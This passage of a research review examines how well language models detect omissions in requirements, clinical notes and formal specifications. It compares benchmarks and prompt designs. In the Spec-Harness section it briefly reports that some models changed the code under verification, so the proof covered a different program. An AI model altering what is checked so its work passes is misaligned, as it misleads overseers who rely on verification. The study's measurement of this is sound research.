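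Newer models did not always detect more flaws. Median recall in the Claude family rose from 0.03 for Opus 4.1 to 0.33 for Opus 4.7, but among OpenAI's models it fell from 0.47 for GPT-5 to 0.30 for GPT-5.5, which also had a false alarm rate of 0.25. Results also varied widely between repeated runs of the same model with the same setup. Opus 4.7 detected between 13 and 50 percent of the flaws, so a single review can badly misrepresent what the model can find. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, and all of them worked from one plain prompt without examples.

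Flaws were easier to find in a weaker document. Shefa and colleagues repeated the test on 20 requirements that student engineers with no training in the subject had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5's recall rose to 0.61 and its false alarm rate fell to 0.03. A critic that does well on rough drafts may therefore do much worse on a document that experienced engineers have already improved, where the remaining omissions are likely to be subtle.

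### Precision can make incompleteness look easy

In 2024, Mahbub and colleagues tested GPT-4 on requirements documents, and its precision was higher for incompleteness than for inconsistency or ambiguity, according to Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. Shefa and colleagues give the precision as between 41 and 61 percent, depending on the case. Precision doesn't count the flaws that GPT-4 missed, and it depends on how common each flaw is, so this result doesn't establish that GPT-4 is good at finding incompleteness.

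Incompleteness can be very common. K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Requests*, had two people annotate 100 feature requests for the apps of Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging service. They found 57 of the requests incomplete. One request, for grouped notifications in the Mastodon app, did not specify how many names a group should display. The most common type of ambiguity, a word with more than one meaning, affected only 24 requests. A critic that flagged every request for both flaws would therefore have a precision of 0.57 on incompleteness and 0.24 on this type of ambiguity, even if it could not detect either.

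The results for Opus 4.7 show how much this can matter. Its median precision was lower on completeness (0.33) than on ambiguity (0.50), the opposite order from GPT-4's. But twice as many of the requirements were ambiguous as incomplete. If four of the 13 had each flaw, the model's mean recall and false alarm rates in the table would give a precision of about 0.58 on completeness and 0.46 on ambiguity, which reverses the order.

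The difference between the two studies may therefore come from how common the flaws were. The task may also have contributed. Shefa and colleagues class Mahbub's work among studies of whole sets of requirements, where a critic can report missing requirements as well as missing detail. The summaries of Mahbub's study give only precision, so GPT-4's lead on incompleteness does not show that it found a larger share of what was missing.

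### A critic that finds almost everything incomplete

High recall can be misleading in this task, because almost any requirement could have more detail. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on two projects: a stopwatch app with ten requirements written by Llama 2 itself, and a smart home with 63 requirements. At least four people with a background in software engineering judged each requirement on nine criteria, and the majority verdict was the answer key. If there was no majority, or most people were unsure, the requirement counted as flawed.

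On the stopwatch project, Llama's recall was 0.89 and its precision was 0.50. On the larger smart home project, its recall was 0.74 and its precision was 0.13. The published counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound cases in the stopwatch project and about 59% in the smart home project.

Llama's judgments of completeness alone were nearly useless as a filter. In the stopwatch project, Llama and the participants each judged eight of the ten requirements incomplete, and seven of these were the same. Eight requirements picked at random would include about 6.4 of the participants' eight on average. In the smart home project, the participants considered ten of the 63 requirements incomplete and Llama considered 48 incomplete, so Llama wrongly flagged at least 38 of the 53 that the participants considered complete.

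Errors fared no better. Llama judged 36 of the smart home requirements incorrect, while the participants judged none of them incorrect.

Llama's results are almost the opposite of those for Opus 4.7, which missed most flaws but raised few false alarms. The models were released years apart, but the prompts also differed. Shefa and colleagues asked for all the judgements in a single response, while Lubos and colleagues asked about one requirement and one criterion at a time and always requested an improved version, even if the requirement was sound. Jin and Chen found that asking models for a fix during code review made them reject more correct programs, and the same may have happened here.

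### Withholding part of a document

Researchers can test whether a model finds whole missing requirements by removing some from an existing document and checking whether the model suggests what they removed. *Improving Requirements Completeness* did this with 40 public specifications, using 20 to develop the method and 20 to test it. The model was BERT, an early language model with about 110 million parameters, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it.

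The researchers split each specification at random and gave BERT only one part. The method then worked as follows:

1. It hid one noun or verb at a time in the visible sentences.
2. BERT proposed 15 words for each gap.
3. The method discarded proposals that already appeared in the visible part, along with very common or vague words.
4. The researchers compared the remaining proposals with the terms that appeared only in the withheld part, and counted close matches in meaning as well as identical words.

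In the paper's example, a visible requirement is that the system settle quickly after reconfiguration, to maximise availability. When the word "availability" is hidden, BERT's predictions for it include "stability". A withheld requirement covers what the system should do when it detects stability problems, so the prediction is a clue to the missing requirement.

The researchers tried withholding half of each specification and then only a tenth:

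| Share withheld | Missing terms that BERT hinted at | Proposals that matched a missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 10% | 39% | 2% |

When less of the specification was withheld, BERT's proposals hinted at nearly the same share of the missing terms, but they became much less useful. About one proposal in eight matched something missing when half the specification was withheld. With a tenth withheld, it was about one in 44, because BERT had more text to generate proposals from and there was less to find. The search argument predicts this pattern.

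The researchers trained a classifier to filter out irrelevant proposals, using features such as how often a word occurred in Wikipedia articles on the same subject. With half the text withheld, the strictest version raised the share of useful proposals by about 36 percentage points but lowered the share of missing terms found by about 20 points. With a tenth withheld, it raised the share of useful proposals by only about six points.

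The percentages understate BERT's usefulness in one respect, because a proposal that matched nothing in the withheld text counted as wrong even if it pointed to a requirement that the original specification also lacked. They overstate it in another, because a matching word does not state a requirement. "Stability" might remind an engineer to consider what happens when the system becomes unstable, but the engineer still has to work out the required behaviour. The researchers did not test whether engineers found the suggestions helpful.

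### Detecting an underspecified task

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models with a variant of the withholding design that removed detail from programming tasks. It started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged sufficiently specified. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue that kept its specific terms but left out much of the detail, including code snippets and error messages.

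Coding agents received either the full issue or the shortened one. The prompt allowed them to ask the user questions, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded whether the agents asked any in their first three turns. A question about a shortened issue counted as a detection, and a question about a full issue as a false alarm. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. The strongest prompt said that asking questions was critical to success.

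| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | False alarm rate, neutral prompt | Recall, strongest prompt | False alarm rate, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

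The effect of the stronger prompt varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Llama went from asking about nearly half of all issues to asking about almost all of them, whether or not anything was missing. DeepSeek asked fewer questions, even though the prompt encouraged them more.

These figures depend on both how well a model notices missing detail and how readily it asks about it. Qwen never asked a question when asking was optional. In a separate experiment that required questions, it asked about six per issue and gained slightly more new information than any other model, measured by comparing its knowledge before and after asking, so it could evidently identify things worth asking about. When it didn't ask, it sometimes filled the gaps from its own knowledge, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that correct guesses may have raised its success rate.

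When the models had to ask questions, GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue. All six models then solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they had without asking, which also confirmed that the missing details mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on the full issues. It asked about four questions and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen, because it first explored the code for the details available there and saved its questions for those that only the user knew.

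The shortened issues may have been easy to recognise. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that issues users had left underspecified contained more code snippets, error messages and file references than the shortened ones. An agent could therefore rely partly on the absence of such material, much as models could recognise the Harry Potter lines in *AbsenceBench*. An issue that contains a long error message but omits the intended behaviour would be a harder test. Agents also earned credit for asking any question, so recall here does not mean that they identified the missing detail. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

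### Human reviewers, alone and with a critic

People do not always agree on what is missing either. In the study of feature requests, annotators marked ambiguity by highlighting the unclear words, but they marked incompleteness by describing what was missing, since there was no text to highlight. K C and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over three batches of requests, kappa was 0.65, 0.40 and 0.87 for incompleteness, and 0.55, 0.65 and 0.65 for ambiguity.

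Agreement on incompleteness therefore varied more but was not generally lower. This resembles the earlier result for physicians, who caught about the same share of omissions as of errors. Agreement does not measure recall, however, since two annotators can overlook the same gap. The annotators also spent 15 to 20 minutes on each request, time that few reviewers of a long document would have.

A critic's verdict can change what people count as missing. Lubos and colleagues had participants judge requirements again after seeing Llama's verdicts and explanations. Precision on the stopwatch project rose from 0.50 to 0.88 because participants accepted many of the flaws Llama had reported. Recall rose to 1.0, meaning they no longer counted any flaw Llama had missed.

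The withdrawn flaws all concerned one requirement, that the app display the total time elapsed since the last reset. Participants first judged it incomplete, ambiguous and badly formed. Llama found nothing wrong with it on those three criteria, and the participants then agreed. They may have been right to change their minds, but the case shows how a critic that misses an omission could also lead a human reviewer not to report it.

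Broccia and colleagues tested more directly whether a critic helps people inspect requirements. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students inspected the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT and one without. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second, a week later. The documents contained 40 and 39 requirements. About half of the requirements had a "smell", a sign of possible trouble such as a vague pronoun or a weak verb.

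The students' average F1 score for detecting smells was about 8 percent higher without ChatGPT, and they took about the same time with or without it. The 95 percent credible intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Broccia and colleagues also report that students who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7 percent between sessions, compared with 12 percent for the others.

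The design makes it hard to separate these two findings. One group used ChatGPT only in the first session and the other only in the second. If the groups differed in how much they learned between sessions, that difference would look the same as an effect of ChatGPT in the four group averages. The trial is a reason to doubt that an AI assistant automatically helps novices, but it is weak evidence of how much one harms them.

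This is even weaker evidence about omissions. Most of the nine smell types were flaws in the existing text, such as subjective language, contradictory requirements and inconsistent numbers. The closest to an omission was the passive voice, which can leave out who performs an action. A student could have found every smell in the document without noticing that a whole requirement was missing.

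## Formal specifications that verify but say too little

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its requirements for every permitted input. It cannot work from ordinary prose, so the requirements must be written in a mathematical language, as a formal specification. The proof does not cover any requirement that the specification omits.

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which restricts the outputs. A successful proof means that whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the output satisfies the postcondition. Several specification languages introduce a postcondition with the word `ensures`. The postcondition `ensures true` holds whatever the program returns, so the verifier accepts any output.

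Most weak specifications are less obvious. This one is for the earlier `pass_rate` function, which has the wrong comparison and no branch for an empty list:

```
requires len(marks) > 0
ensures  0 <= result <= 1
```

The faulty function satisfies this specification. The postcondition accepts any share between 0 and 1, so it does not expose the wrong comparison. The requirement defines what to return for empty lists, but the precondition excludes them, which hides the missing branch.

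Preconditions and postconditions can each be too weak or too strong, with different effects on verification:

| Clause | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Admits invalid inputs, so a correct program may fail | Excludes valid inputs, so a program that mishandles them may pass |
| Postcondition | Accepts wrong outputs, so a wrong program may pass | Rejects right outputs, so a correct program may fail |

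Under the labelling rule, a clause that is too weak is an omission and one that is too strong is an error.

### Testing a specification with wrong programs

One way to find out whether a specification is too weak is to try it on programs that are known to be wrong. Suppose a function should sort a list in ascending order. For the input [3, 1, 1], the right output is [1, 1, 3]. Here are four wrong programs and two possible postconditions:

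| Wrong program | Output | Is the output ascending? | Is it a permutation of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an empty list | [] | Yes | No |
| Return the input unchanged | [3, 1, 1] | No | Yes |
| Sort and drop duplicates | [1, 3] | Yes | No |
| Sort in descending order | [3, 1, 1] | No | Yes |

The postcondition "the output is ascending" rejects two of the four programs, for a score of 0.5. Adding "the output is a permutation of the input" (the same items, each the same number of times) rejects the other two and raises the score to 1.0.

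Each wrong program that the specification accepts shows that the specification omits a requirement. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is ascending", but it clearly does not sort its input. Its wrong output makes the omission visible, just as running a faulty program reveals an error.

A witness needs two checks. Software can check that the specification accepts the program, but showing that the program is wrong requires a reference, such as a test or the original requirement. The witness also doesn't identify the missing clause. Someone could respond to the empty list by requiring the output to have the same length as the input, but the specification would still say too little.

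To apply this method at scale, researchers generate the wrong programs automatically by making small changes to a correct one. The changed versions are called mutants. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measure the completeness of a set of postconditions in this way:

1. They take a working method from an open-source project, along with the project's tests.
2. They create mutants by applying standard edits, such as altering a condition, and by asking a language model to rewrite a line so that it introduces a defect.
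3. They discard any mutant that passes all the tests, since it may behave just like the original, and any mutant that crashes in normal use.
4. They run the original method with the postconditions switched on. If every test passes and no postcondition fails, the set counts as correct.
5. They run each mutant in the same way. If a postcondition fails, the set has rejected the mutant.
6. A correct set that rejects every mutant counts as complete.

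### What a perfect score can miss

A perfect score means only that the specification rejected the wrong programs it was tested against. In the sorting example, "the output is ascending and has the same length as the input" also rejects all four mutants, but it accepts a fifth program that returns [0, 0, 0]. None of the four mutants keeps the length and replaces the items, so the specification's failure to require the same items did not lower its score.

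The inputs matter too. On [3, 1, 2], the program that drops duplicates returns the right answer, so no correct postcondition would reject it.

When Zhang and Zhai used only one of their two sources of mutants, 4 to 19 percent of the GPT-5 postcondition sets that seemed complete failed to reject a mutant from the other source. The range covers two programming languages and three kinds of prompt. Using both sources reduces the problem, but a mutant still has to fail one of the project's tests to enter the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to detect that postconditions omit a behaviour if the tests do not cover it. Zhang and Zhai also removed some mutants that no postcondition could reject under the available tests.

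Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, found a similar effect when they asked 24 models to formalise 40 short programming tasks. They began with manually written tests that exercised every branch of the reference programs. Adding automatically generated tests, some from mutants, exposed wrong specifications that the manual tests would have accepted.

### Correct but incomplete postconditions

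*POSTCONDBENCH* contains 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 projects. Each method has about 24 mutants on average. Every method comes with a set of postconditions that rejects all its mutants, so a complete answer always exists. A language model wrote about two-thirds of these sets, and experts completed the rest. Five models wrote postconditions from the code, from the comments that describe it, or from both. These are the average results for a single attempt, in percent:

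| Model | Incorrect | Correct but incomplete | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 22.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so which model ranks higher depends on whether a benchmark measures correctness or completeness.

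The table does not directly compare errors with omissions. Zhang and Zhai tested only the correct sets for completeness, so an incorrect set may have omissions too. Many of the incorrect sets also failed for reasons unrelated to the requirement. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude, 54 percent misused the specification language or its functions, and 34 percent imposed a requirement that neither the code nor the comments supported. When the prompt included a short guide to the language, Claude's share of correct sets reached 81 percent but its share of complete sets only 28 percent, so fixing the misuse of the language left most of the omissions in place.

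To see what was missing, Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that correct sets from GPT-5 and Claude had failed to reject:

| What the postconditions left out | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Constraints on the returned value | 78% |
| Constraints on the state of an object | 16% |
| Guards against a crash while checking the result | 6% |

The returned value is the most obvious thing to specify, and in about a third of the 50 cases it was something simple, such as a number. One example is a function that calculates the distance between two vectors. Claude's postconditions required the result to be a decimal number, to be at least zero, and to equal zero exactly when the vectors are the same. A correct distance meets these conditions, but when the vectors differ, so does the result of a mutant that adds 1 to the sum of squares before taking the square root. The complete set of postconditions states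 the formula for the distance.

In this example, completing the postcondition means repeating the calculation in another form. If the model takes the formula from the code, it may also copy the code's bugs, and the buggy code will then pass verification. Working from a description of the intended behaviour avoids this problem, but the description may contain less detail. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for 29 percent of methods when it saw only the code and 18 percent when it saw only the comments.

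### Specifications that have already passed a verifier

Zhang and Zhai checked postconditions by running tests, whereas *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications that a verifier had accepted. The study ran six language models with 11 prompt configurations, along with two older tools, on 782 Java methods and obtained 14,936 verified specifications. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, and 1,888 outputs were the original program without annotations. In another 5.6 percent, the model had changed the code, so the proof applied to a different program.

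One example is a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. For a lowercase input, a model's specification of this method requires only that the output be some capital letter, and for an uppercase input it requires nothing. A program that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition is also too strong, because it allows only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order, which excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted the specification without an error.

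*Spec-Harness* tests such specifications by altering outputs instead of programs. It runs the reference method to obtain pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For each pair, it replaces the method's body with a stub that returns the recorded output, then uses the verifier to prove that the specification accepts or rejects that output. It then alters the output, for example by adding 1 to a number, and repeats the check. The precondition should accept inputs that the method can handle and reject those that make it fail. Wrong and weak clauses get separate scores, so an author can see whether to loosen or tighten each part.

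At a threshold of 0.75, 65.2 percent of the verified specifications accepted enough correct outputs, but only 40.1 percent rejected enough altered ones, and 35.6 percent did both. Misu and colleagues scored specifications zero on every measure if they had no postcondition or came with changed code. Of the remaining specifications, about 88 percent accepted enough correct outputs and 54 percent rejected enough altered ones, so weakness was still the more common problem.

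Some of this weakness comes from preconditions that are too strong, since a postcondition has no effect on an input that the precondition excludes. The most extreme case is Houdini, an older tool that generates candidate clauses from templates and removes those that the verifier disproves. It had the study's highest verification rate, 94 percent of the methods in one benchmark. However, the verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulated. In 91 percent of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the proof succeeded because the precondition ruled out every valid input.

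The mechanical scores are imperfect. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, and their judgement of whether each was adequate matched the combined score for the postcondition in 67 cases. Before discussion, the students' ratings of completeness agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93).

An earlier benchmark, FormalBench, mutates the code and counts the mutants that fail verification. According to Misu and colleagues, this count includes mutants for which the verifier ran out of time. In their sample, only 27 percent of the apparent detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant. An empty specification for the letter-swapping method scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove an unrelated safety check in one mutant. Yet on the 55 specifications that both methods could score, FormalBench's ranking matched the students' ratings of completeness more closely than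 the *Spec-Harness* score did (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.45). FormalBench's score is useful for ranking specifications but gives an author little idea of what to repair.

Misu and colleagues also gave coding agents the *Spec-Harness* scores while the agents worked. With feedback only from the verifier, OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.1 Sol, produced specifications that verified and met the threshold for 60 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and 25 percent in the other. With the scores, it reached 75 and 41 percent on tests it had not seen. It improved without counterexamples, knowing only which clause was too weak or too strong. Claude Code improved less, from 52 to 62 percent on the first benchmark and from 23 to 28 percent on the second, and its verification rate fell because stronger specifications are harder to prove within ten tool calls.

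### Writing specifications from a problem statement

Both studies usually gave the models code to describe. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave them only a problem written in English. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each task, an agent had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust, but not the program.

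Agarwal and colleagues tested the specifications on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's solutions. A hack can supply an invalid input that the precondition should reject, or a wrong output from a real program that the postcondition should reject. These examples come from programs that people wrote to solve the problems, so they may expose omissions that small automatic edits would not.

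The published rates make it possible to separate specifications that only accepted too much from the other failures. The table gives percentages of the 581 tasks for three of the six models:

| Model | Passed every test | Failed only tests that call for a rejection | Failed other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 7.6 | 41.3 |

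The last column includes specifications that did not compile and those that were both too weak and too strong, so it is not a count of errors. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote 191 specifications that compiled but failed a test. Of these, 109 failed only on cases they should have rejected, so they were too weak, apart from any that the evaluator could not decide. At least for this model, omissions account for more than half of the wrong specifications.

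The set-up may have encouraged omissions. Agents could check their drafts against three sample cases that a good specification should accept, but had none that it should reject. The feedback could therefore reveal a clause that was too strong but not one that was too weak.

Some of the omissions would matter a lot to anyone relying on a proof. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6. Another problem asked for the rectangle that minimises a certain ratio, and the model's specification accepted any valid rectangle. In a third, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that omitted a guarantee about the input that any proof of a correct solution would need.

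GPT-5.3 Codex could usually solve the problems whose specifications it had got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had it write ordinary Python programs for 187 of these problems, and 153 of the programs passed their tests. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem even when its specification leaves out some of what a correct answer requires.

### Tests that check the specification

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) show how ordinary tests can catch weak postconditions in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When Dafny checks a test that calls a method, it uses only the method's specification, not its code. If the specification is too weak to imply the expected result, the test fails verification even though the method passed.

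Their clearest example is a search that returns the position of a value in a list, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two postconditions:

- If the result is −1, the value is not in the list.
- If the result is 0 or more, it is a valid position that holds the value.

Dafny verified the method against both conditions, but a result of −2 also satisfies them because neither applies to it. Dafny therefore could not prove the test that searching for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] gives position 1. Adding the condition that the result is at least −1 and less than the list's length repaired the specification. In another attempt, the model also required the first matching position, which the description did not ask for. To catch such an extra requirement, a developer can add an assertion that should fail, such as that a search for 3 in the same list always returns position 0.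 If Dafny proves it, the specification is too strong.

Faria and colleagues gave 110 short programs, with comments and tests but no annotations, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Working in parallel and using the verifier's messages to repair their attempts, the models produced a version that passed both the proof and the tests for 98.2 percent of the programs. The researchers then examined 165 failed attempts by Claude, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the method verified but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing, so the verifier alone would have accepted them.

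The preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to an expert's in 106 of the 110 programs. Three of the other four had a precondition that was too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. This is far better than the 35.6 percent that met the threshold in *Spec-Harness*, but the results are only loosely comparable because the models in the Dafny study were mostly stronger and saw a description of the intended behaviour. Their specifications also had to pass tests that a weak postcondition would fail. A specification that passes can still lack a property that no test covers.

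### How well critics review specifications

Nearly all of this evidence is about models writing specifications. It shows that they often write specifications that are too weak, but not how often a critic would notice. Of these studies, only the one by Agarwal and colleagues had a model review finished specifications and compared its verdicts with test results.

GPT-5.3 Codex judged whether each of its own 527 specifications that compiled was correct, given the problem statement and a few test cases. It rejected 142 of the 191 wrong specifications and 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Its recall of 0.74 and false alarm rate of 0.08 are much better than those of most critics of agents' patches. Some of the 26 may have had real flaws that the tests missed.

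Agarwal and colleagues did not report whether the 49 specifications that the critic wrongly approved were too weak or too strong. The earlier count gives rough bounds on the critic's recall for omissions. If all 49 were among the 109 specifications that only accepted too much, recall would be 0.55 (60 of 109). If none were, it would be 1.0. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the critic found omissions less often than errors.

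The critic also had favourable conditions. It could check each specification against the problem statement, each specification covered a single short task, and it only had to approve or reject the specification. But it was reviewing its own work and may have repeated its original misreading of the problem.

A stricter experiment would give the critic complete specifications and copies with one clause removed. It would credit the critic with detecting an omission only if the critic supplied a wrong program that the incomplete specification accepts. Software could check that the program meets the incomplete specification, and checking it against the complete one could confirm that it is wrong.

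## Experiments that change what the critic is asked

A critic told to look for errors may detect an omission and not report it, because it wasn't told that omissions count. In that case, rewording the instructions could raise recall without adding false alarms. But new instructions can also just make the critic report more problems, real or not, so any gain in recall has to be weighed against the change in false alarms. The most careful studies of such changes come from outside software.

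### Naming omissions in the prompt

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in short written arguments about whether the action in a picture was morally acceptable. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that the conclusion depended on and smoothing the surrounding text. They created errors by making the argument contradict itself or by adding a detail that neither the picture nor its description supported.

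One experiment compared three prompts. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three types of flaw and asked which of them, if any, was present. The omission prompt also told the critic to check whether the argument lacked a premise needed for its verdict.

| Prompt | False alarm rate | Recall, omissions | Recall, contradictions | Recall, invented details |
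|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Taxonomy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Omission | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The taxonomy prompt improved detection, raising recall on omissions by 48 points and recall on errors by about 20 without increasing false alarms. The omission prompt mostly traded misses for false alarms. It caught another 11 percent of the omissions but flagged another 30 percent of the sound arguments, so recall minus the false alarm rate fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Recall on errors also fell, and Park and colleagues suggest that the critic had started to report omissions everywhere.

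Part of the gain from the taxonomy prompt may come from telling the critic what to report, since a missing premise is not obviously a "factual or logical error". The experiment may also overstate the prompt's benefit, because when the researchers prepared the flawed arguments, they kept an edit only if a model applying the same taxonomy could find the intended flaw.

Asking the same question repeatedly did little to help the critic find omissions. In a test with five calls per argument, the critic identified every contradiction in every call but missed 58 percent of the omissions in all five calls, so no voting scheme could have recovered those omissions.

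People had the same weakness in this study. Each of 800 online participants judged one argument, and 39 percent of those shown an omission reported a flaw, compared with 69 percent of those shown a contradiction and about 16 percent of those shown a sound argument. The physicians in the study that Fox and colleagues cite, however, caught omissions and errors about equally often. The tasks may explain the difference, because a reader can supply an obvious step in an argument without noticing that it is missing, but cannot supply a missing fact about a patient. Still, the conflicting results weaken the case that omissions are harder to detect only for models.

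### Changes that barely helped with clinical notes

Fox and colleagues ran the most complete controlled test of review procedures, using the clinical notes and transcripts described earlier. The test set had 112 sound notes and the flawed notes the researchers had made from them, 293 with an omission and 202 with an error.

Making the omissions was harder than expected because clinical notes are repetitive. About a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place, and 44 percent of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the researchers' checks. The final set has 150 notes with the fact completely removed, 86 in which a fragment of it remains, and 57 in which it is still fully stated elsewhere.

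Fox and colleagues tested eight basic critics, covering every combination of three choices: whether to ask about completeness as well as faithfulness, whether to request a verdict or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. All eight were much better at detecting errors than omissions, and the best had a paired discrimination of only 0.63 on omissions. They also tried rewording the prompt of a critic that their company uses and using software to search for a better prompt.

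| Change | Average gain in paired discrimination on omissions | Effect on single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness too | +0.05 | Detection and false alarms both rose |
| Ask for a score instead of a verdict | +0.05 | Detection and false alarms both fell |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 | Both rates changed little |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | +0.05 | Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1% |
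| Search automatically for a better prompt | −0.02 and 0.00 in two trials | No reliable change |

Telling the critic to report omissions was the only wording change that raised detection without adding false alarms, which agrees with the result for the taxonomy prompt. The company's original prompt had said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, so the critic needed to be told explicitly to report omissions.

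In the automatic search, one model read a critic's mistakes and rewrote the critic's prompt. One new prompt gained 5.2 points on the notes used to select it but lost 2.3 points on notes from other consultations. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results come mainly from one OpenAI model with reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a plain prompt that covered completeness, flagging 20 percent of the notes with an omission and 2 percent of the sound ones. Its paired discrimination was still much higher on errors (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). Gemini cannot run without reasoning, so the comparison does not show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

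### Listing the facts and checking each one

The changes that helped most replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed questions about named facts. Fox and colleagues built a list-then-check procedure with four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
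3. The critic decides for each fact whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all. A further check looks again for any fact that seems absent.
4. The procedure flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The automatic search had independently produced a prompt that does much the same in a single call. It tells the critic to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one, and give a score out of 10. The prompt helped little with reasoning off, because the critic had no room to write out the list. With reasoning on, the critic gave most sound notes exactly 10, so any lower score could be used to flag a faulty note. Fox and colleagues ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

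| Procedure | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-then-check in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | $0.45 |
| List-then-check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | $0.046 |

Both versions clearly improve on the best of the eight basic critics, which flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the sound ones. Even the better version misses more than 60 percent of the notes with an omission. The separate calls cost about ten times as much as the single call, which returns only a number, but they show the clinician which fact is missing, such as an allergy to clindamycin.

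Detection also depends on how the procedure combines its verdicts. If it averages them, one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the result. Sound notes covered 95.3 percent of their facts on average, compared with 92.9 percent for notes with an omission. On a subset of 131 notes with an omission, a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent using the same verdicts and with the same false alarm rate. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection on the full set to 59 percent but also flagged 36 percent of the sound notes, as expected from the search argument.

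To find out which part of the procedure helped, Fox and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the same subset:

| What the critic did | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave one score, with no list | 0.57 |
| Gave one score, with the list in its prompt | 0.63 |
| Gave one score, with the list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.79 |

About a third of the improvement comes from having a list, and the rest comes from asking for a separate verdict on each item. A team that pastes a checklist into a prompt but asks for one overall score will therefore lose much of the benefit.

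The evidence for the single-call version is less clear. With the same amount of reasoning, a plain prompt that never mentions a list reached the same paired discrimination as the list-then-check prompt, 0.67, so reasoning may account for most of the single-call result. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would also give sound notes a perfect score and so provide a usable threshold.

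The result could also be circular, because the researchers built their test notes from lists of facts in the transcript. A different list-based critic, with its own prompts and list, scored about as well on the same notes, which makes circularity less likely. But Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the procedure they recommend, so an independent replication would be valuable.

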